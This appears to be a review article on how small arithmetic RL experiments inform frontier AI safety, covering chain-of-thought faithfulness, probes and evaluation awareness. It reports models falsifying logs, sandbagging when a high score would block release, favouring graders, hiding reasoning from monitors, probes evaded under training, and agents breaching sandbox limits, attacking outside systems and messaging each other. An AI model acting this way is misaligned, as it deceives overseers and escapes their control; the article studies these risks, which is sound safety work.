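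*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured what share of the steps in a model's chain of thought were necessary for its answer. For o4-mini, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The paper attributes this to RL, but the evidence is weak because it compares models from different companies, and xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained one of them. On the sixth task, medical exam questions, only 24% of the steps were necessary. Medical questions depend more on recalled facts than arithmetic does, and the same is probably true of many questions about biological weapons. A chain of thought that is informative in Countdown may therefore be much less informative in biology.

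Researchers can also change training to make the chain of thought more informative. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with a hint in the prompt and programming tasks with a loophole. The changes made models more likely to show in their reasoning when they were using the hint or loophole.

A chain of thought may not reveal why a model behaves as it does, even when the model needs it to solve the problem. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined tests in which o3 sometimes lied or broke rules, often for reasons that were unclear from its chain of thought. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the version from late in capabilities training reasoned about how it was being graded or watched in 54.9% of samples and falsified the log in 95.2%. For the released model,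 the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the released model had stopped thinking about graders or had only stopped writing about them. Arithmetic experiments don't raise that question, because a wrong sum can be explained without identifying a motive.

### Could internal signals give a warning?

The Countdown experiments give the best reason to hope that capabilities that matter for safety can be detected before they appear in a model's answers. A probe could detect that an attempt had reached the target before the model wrote its verdict, and switching off a few attention heads changed the verdict. The same approach might show that a model has found a loophole or identified its prompt as a test.

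The Countdown probe worked because the researchers could label every example exactly, but nobody has such labels for hidden goals. Geodesic illustrates the difficulty by simulating two patterns of thought that work equally well on the training task. In new situations, one pattern leads the model to do the task properly, while the other usually leads it to fail on purpose. Runs that end up with either pattern look identical during training, because both patterns earn the same reward. As in the Geodesic simulation described earlier, whichever pattern is more common at the start becomes the dominant one. A probe could tell the two apart only if researchers already had examples of each.

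Rare behaviour is also hard to monitor because false alarms can far outnumber real cases. In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations. If a probe caught 95% of such cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other conversations, then in a million conversations it would find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. In arithmetic tasks, a verifier could separate the two automatically, but a person or another model would have to read the flagged Codex conversations.

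A probe may also stop working once developers train against it. *Drop the Act* uses a probe for wasted text to filter rollouts during RL. If developers did the same with a probe for dangerous behaviour, training would favour rollouts that the probe doesn't flag. The behaviour might disappear, or it might change so that the probe no longer detects it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give this as a reason for caution about using probes in training.

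The probe for a planted bug described earlier didn't provide a useful early warning, so such warnings may be hard to get even in arithmetic.

### Tests, tools and other agents

An arithmetic problem has a clear goal and a short solution, and the model works on it alone, usually without tools. Nothing suggests that the model would gain from doing badly. Frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, have developed behaviour in training that depends on features that arithmetic problems lack.

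The clearest example comes from an experimental part of o3's training that aimed only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported it in September 2025. They tested whether the model behaves as its developers intend, using tests it had never trained on. The share of samples in which it wrote that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but reasoning about grading and oversight in general increased on both kinds of test.

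In the log test, reasoning about graders increased while the length of the text stayed about the same, so the model wasn't just writing more. The incentive also made a difference. In a set of questions where the prompt said that a high score would block the model's release, various signs of evaluation awareness increased during training, but they didn't increase in a version where a low score would block it.

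In arithmetic experiments, a low score means that the model lacks the skill, uses it unreliably or gets the format wrong. With a frontier model, evaluators also have to consider that it may be doing badly on purpose, which would leave its capabilities under-elicited. In a version of an evaluation where a high score would block release, deliberately poor answers rose from 1.7% of samples late in capabilities training to 10.8% in the released o3.

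Even a simple arithmetic task can tell us something about safety if the model is advanced enough. Researchers gave checkpoints from the o3 run a toy problem in which the instructions asked for one kind of number and a hint suggested that another kind would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one, sometimes even when told that people would review its reasoning. A small model that had learned only multiplication wouldn't know what a grader or a review was, so training one on this problem would probably not produce the same result.

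OpenAI has also compared checkpoints from an o3 run by training two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader liked a feature of code and another authority disliked it, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used the feature shows how far the model sided with the grader. For example, if the first copy used it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points. The gap grew during RL. The features were harmless matters of coding style, so the gap measures a tendency to please the grader, not a willingness to do harm.

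The problem extends beyond one training run or company. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, written signs of evaluation awareness also increased during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

Long tasks with tools create further problems. OpenAI has described a model that kept trying when it met the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, where earlier models would have stopped and reported back. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part and exchanged messages, although they were meant to be isolated.

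### How laboratories use small runs

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the attack. It then kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it studied the model's behaviour and checked its safeguards with smaller-scale training and evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place.

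A lab can also use a smaller model to study the whole training process. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers imitated the company's production pipeline with a model about the size of o4-mini. Before RL, they trained it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. In tests unlike the training tasks, additional RL affected the model's behaviour more than those documents did.

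Unlike arithmetic experiments, these runs are smaller versions of the training that the laboratory wants to understand, so they can include tools, long tasks and models with knowledge of testing. Researchers still have to generalize from small runs to large ones, but not from arithmetic to a skill as different as carrying out cyberattacks.

In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model may miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Signs of scheming might appear midway through training and then disappear, either because later training removed the problem or because the model learned to hide it. Apollo Research therefore wants independent evaluators to test intermediate checkpoints and, eventually, to inspect training data and developers' decisions.

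Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming, since no clear case has emerged in ordinary training. Arithmetic could help with part of this problem. One team could plant a flaw in a verifier, train a small model with it, and give the checkpoints to a second team that doesn't know what the flaw is. The first team could then use an exact verifier to check whether the second team had found the flaw, and how early. If a method can't find a flaw planted in an addition task, there is little reason to trust it with a frontier model. Success would be only a first step, because the small model wouldn't be concealing its behavior.

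### Which claims does the evidence support?

The ratings apply to each claim as worded. "Suggestive" means that some evidence points that way but an important assumption remains untested.

| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a whole task can jump while the component skills improve steadily | Supported | Theory and multiplication runs agree, for tasks in which one error ruins the answer |
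| Tests of single stages will show when a model is close to completing a cyberattack | Suggestive | Retries and weaknesses shared by several stages could make the forecast wrong |
| A failed evaluation doesn't rule out an ability that modest further training could bring out | Supported | Arithmetic shows this directly; gpt-oss did the same in biology, largely by no longer refusing |
| Arithmetic results predict how much a frontier model will gain from more RL | Unsupported | gpt-oss hardly improved at hacking |
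| Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that the chain of thought affects the answer | Supported | Cutting the text short made little difference on many Reasoning Gym tasks |
| Models often keep writing reasoning that they once needed and no longer use | Suggestive | The text's effect fell on many tasks, but the text itself often changed too |
| A probe can detect success before the model writes its verdict | Supported | Shown in Countdown, where the target is in the prompt |
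| Probes can reveal hidden goals before a model acts on them | Unsupported | Researchers have no reliable examples to label |
| RL on capabilities can make a model reason more about tests and rewards | Supported | The evidence comes from frontier training, not arithmetic |
| Good behaviour in arithmetic training carries over to long tasks with tools and other agents | Unsupported | Arithmetic tasks lack the conditions in which the failures occurred |
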